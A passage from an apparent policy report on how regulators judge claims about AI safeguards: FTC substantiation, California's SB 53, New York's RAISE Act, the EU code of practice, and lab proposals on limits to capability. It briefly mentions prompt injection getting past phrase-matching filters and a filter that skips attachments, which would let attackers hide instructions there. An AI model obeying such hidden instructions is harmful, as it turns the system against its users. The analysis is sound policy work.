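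The FTC also requires sellers to have evidence for each meaning that reasonable customers could take from a claim. Ferguson applied this rule to IntelliVision's claim of "zero gender or racial bias" in a separate statement published with the FTC's analysis. "Bias" could refer to the developers' intentions, to their care in training the software or to unequal error rates. IntelliVision didn't say which it meant, and it couldn't support all the reasonable meanings, including equal error rates, as the rule required.

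Under this rule, claiming that an AI safeguard "fully covers prompt injection" would be legally risky. A reasonable buyer could take the claim to mean that the product blocks nearly all such attacks, and a vendor whose filter only matches known phrases has no evidence for that. "Partially mitigates" is safer because few buyers would infer a particular rate from it. Ferguson was explaining only his own vote as a commissioner, but the rule comes from FTC policy statements of 1984, and he chaired the agency when it issued the Workado complaint.

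Making a precise claim is also less risky than it may seem. Workado got into trouble for applying a figure for research abstracts to marketing copy, and Presto for leaving out the people doing the work, so neither case gives a vendor reason to fear publishing a figure with its conditions. The hypothetical email vendor can defend its 60% quarantine rate by producing the test, but it would have to explain the other 40% if it claimed that its product "stops malicious emails".

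The worry is therefore partly right. An accurate figure with its scope stated is about as legally safe as a vague phrase, but it takes more work to produce and keep current. Enforcement punishes bad figures but gives no one a reason to publish good ones. The FTC could change this by imposing the duty in Workado's draft order more often, so that any vendor it catches must describe its evidence beside every later claim.

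Companies have one good reason for leaving out detail. The SolarWinds judge noted that describing a risk with "maximal specificity" can give attackers information to exploit. If a vendor says publicly that its filter ignores attachments, attackers learn where to hide their instructions. But they would probably discover this within a few attempts anyway, and customers can't close a gap they don't know about. When a weakness is harder to find, the vendor can tell customers about it privately and say publicly that it has done so.

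### Laws that let labs write their own standard

Newer laws on advanced AI cover labs' own statements and policies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

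The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption protects a lab whose honest estimate turns out to be wrong, which is sensible when nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe. It also makes a verdict such as "very low risk" hard to challenge. An attorney general would need to show that the lab didn't believe the verdict or had no reasonable basis for it, probably from internal documents. A claim that a model refused 91.5% of requests in a test is much easier to check.

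SB 53 gives labs a stronger reason to be vague than the FTC's rules do, because the state will judge each lab against a framework the lab wrote itself, and a promise of "appropriate" safeguards is hard to break. The law requires large developers to describe how they set danger thresholds and how they decide whether their safeguards are adequate, but it sets no minimum for either.

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The signed act requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. "Unreasonable" would have been a demanding standard if courts had enforced it strictly, but courts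 would have had to decide how good a safeguard must be.

Companies may sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, explain in a report on each model why the remaining risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin for errors in their estimates. They must also describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a lab might have to name the kind of jailbreak that would invalidate it.

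The code's tiers grade how dangerous a model is, mainly by what it can do, as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels do. None of the three texts defines grades of mitigation. Under each, the company proposes its own judgment of whether safeguards are adequate or risks acceptable, although European officials can challenge it. A regulator could instead set bands for the measured performance of safeguards, as safety integrity levels do for failure rates, but it would first need a test that attackers can't make obsolete within months.

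### Who would decide what is adequate

Two proposals from November 2026 would make that answer matter more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. According to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards.

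Under Amodei's plan, officials would have to decide what is adequate whenever they considered blocking a training run. They would need either a published standard or enough expertise to judge each case, and a lab could fairly object if they blocked a run without either. Under Altman and Brockman's plan, the labs would have to agree on a standard among themselves. They would all want to pass the next limit, so they would share an interest in a low standard.

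OpenAI suggests setting the limits by how well a model predicts text, which measures the model's capability but not its safeguards. An agreement could therefore define precisely when a lab must stop, but let it continue once its safeguards are "adequate" without defining that word. To avoid this, the labs or a legislature could agree on the test, the pass mark and the tester before any lab reaches a limit.

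### Decisions that depend on a grade

Outside AI safeguards, some official decisions clearly depend on a grade. Singapore bans the sale of home routers below Level 1 of its security label, and the Pentagon requires a CMMC level for some contracts. Both authorities wrote the grade into a rule and published what a product or company must do to earn it.

None of the FTC and SEC cases depended on a grade of this kind. The agencies compared a company's claims with test results, internal records or what happened at a school entrance. The defence-contract settlements come closest to depending on a grade, but the government pursued MORSECORP for failing to correct a score it knew was wrong, rather than for having a low one.

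No decision described here about AI safeguards can be traced to a label such as "partially mitigated" or "fully covered". A regulator could not easily base a decision on such labels, because if it barred a vendor from selling a "partial" product, the vendor could relabel the product "full" without changing it or contradicting any published definition.
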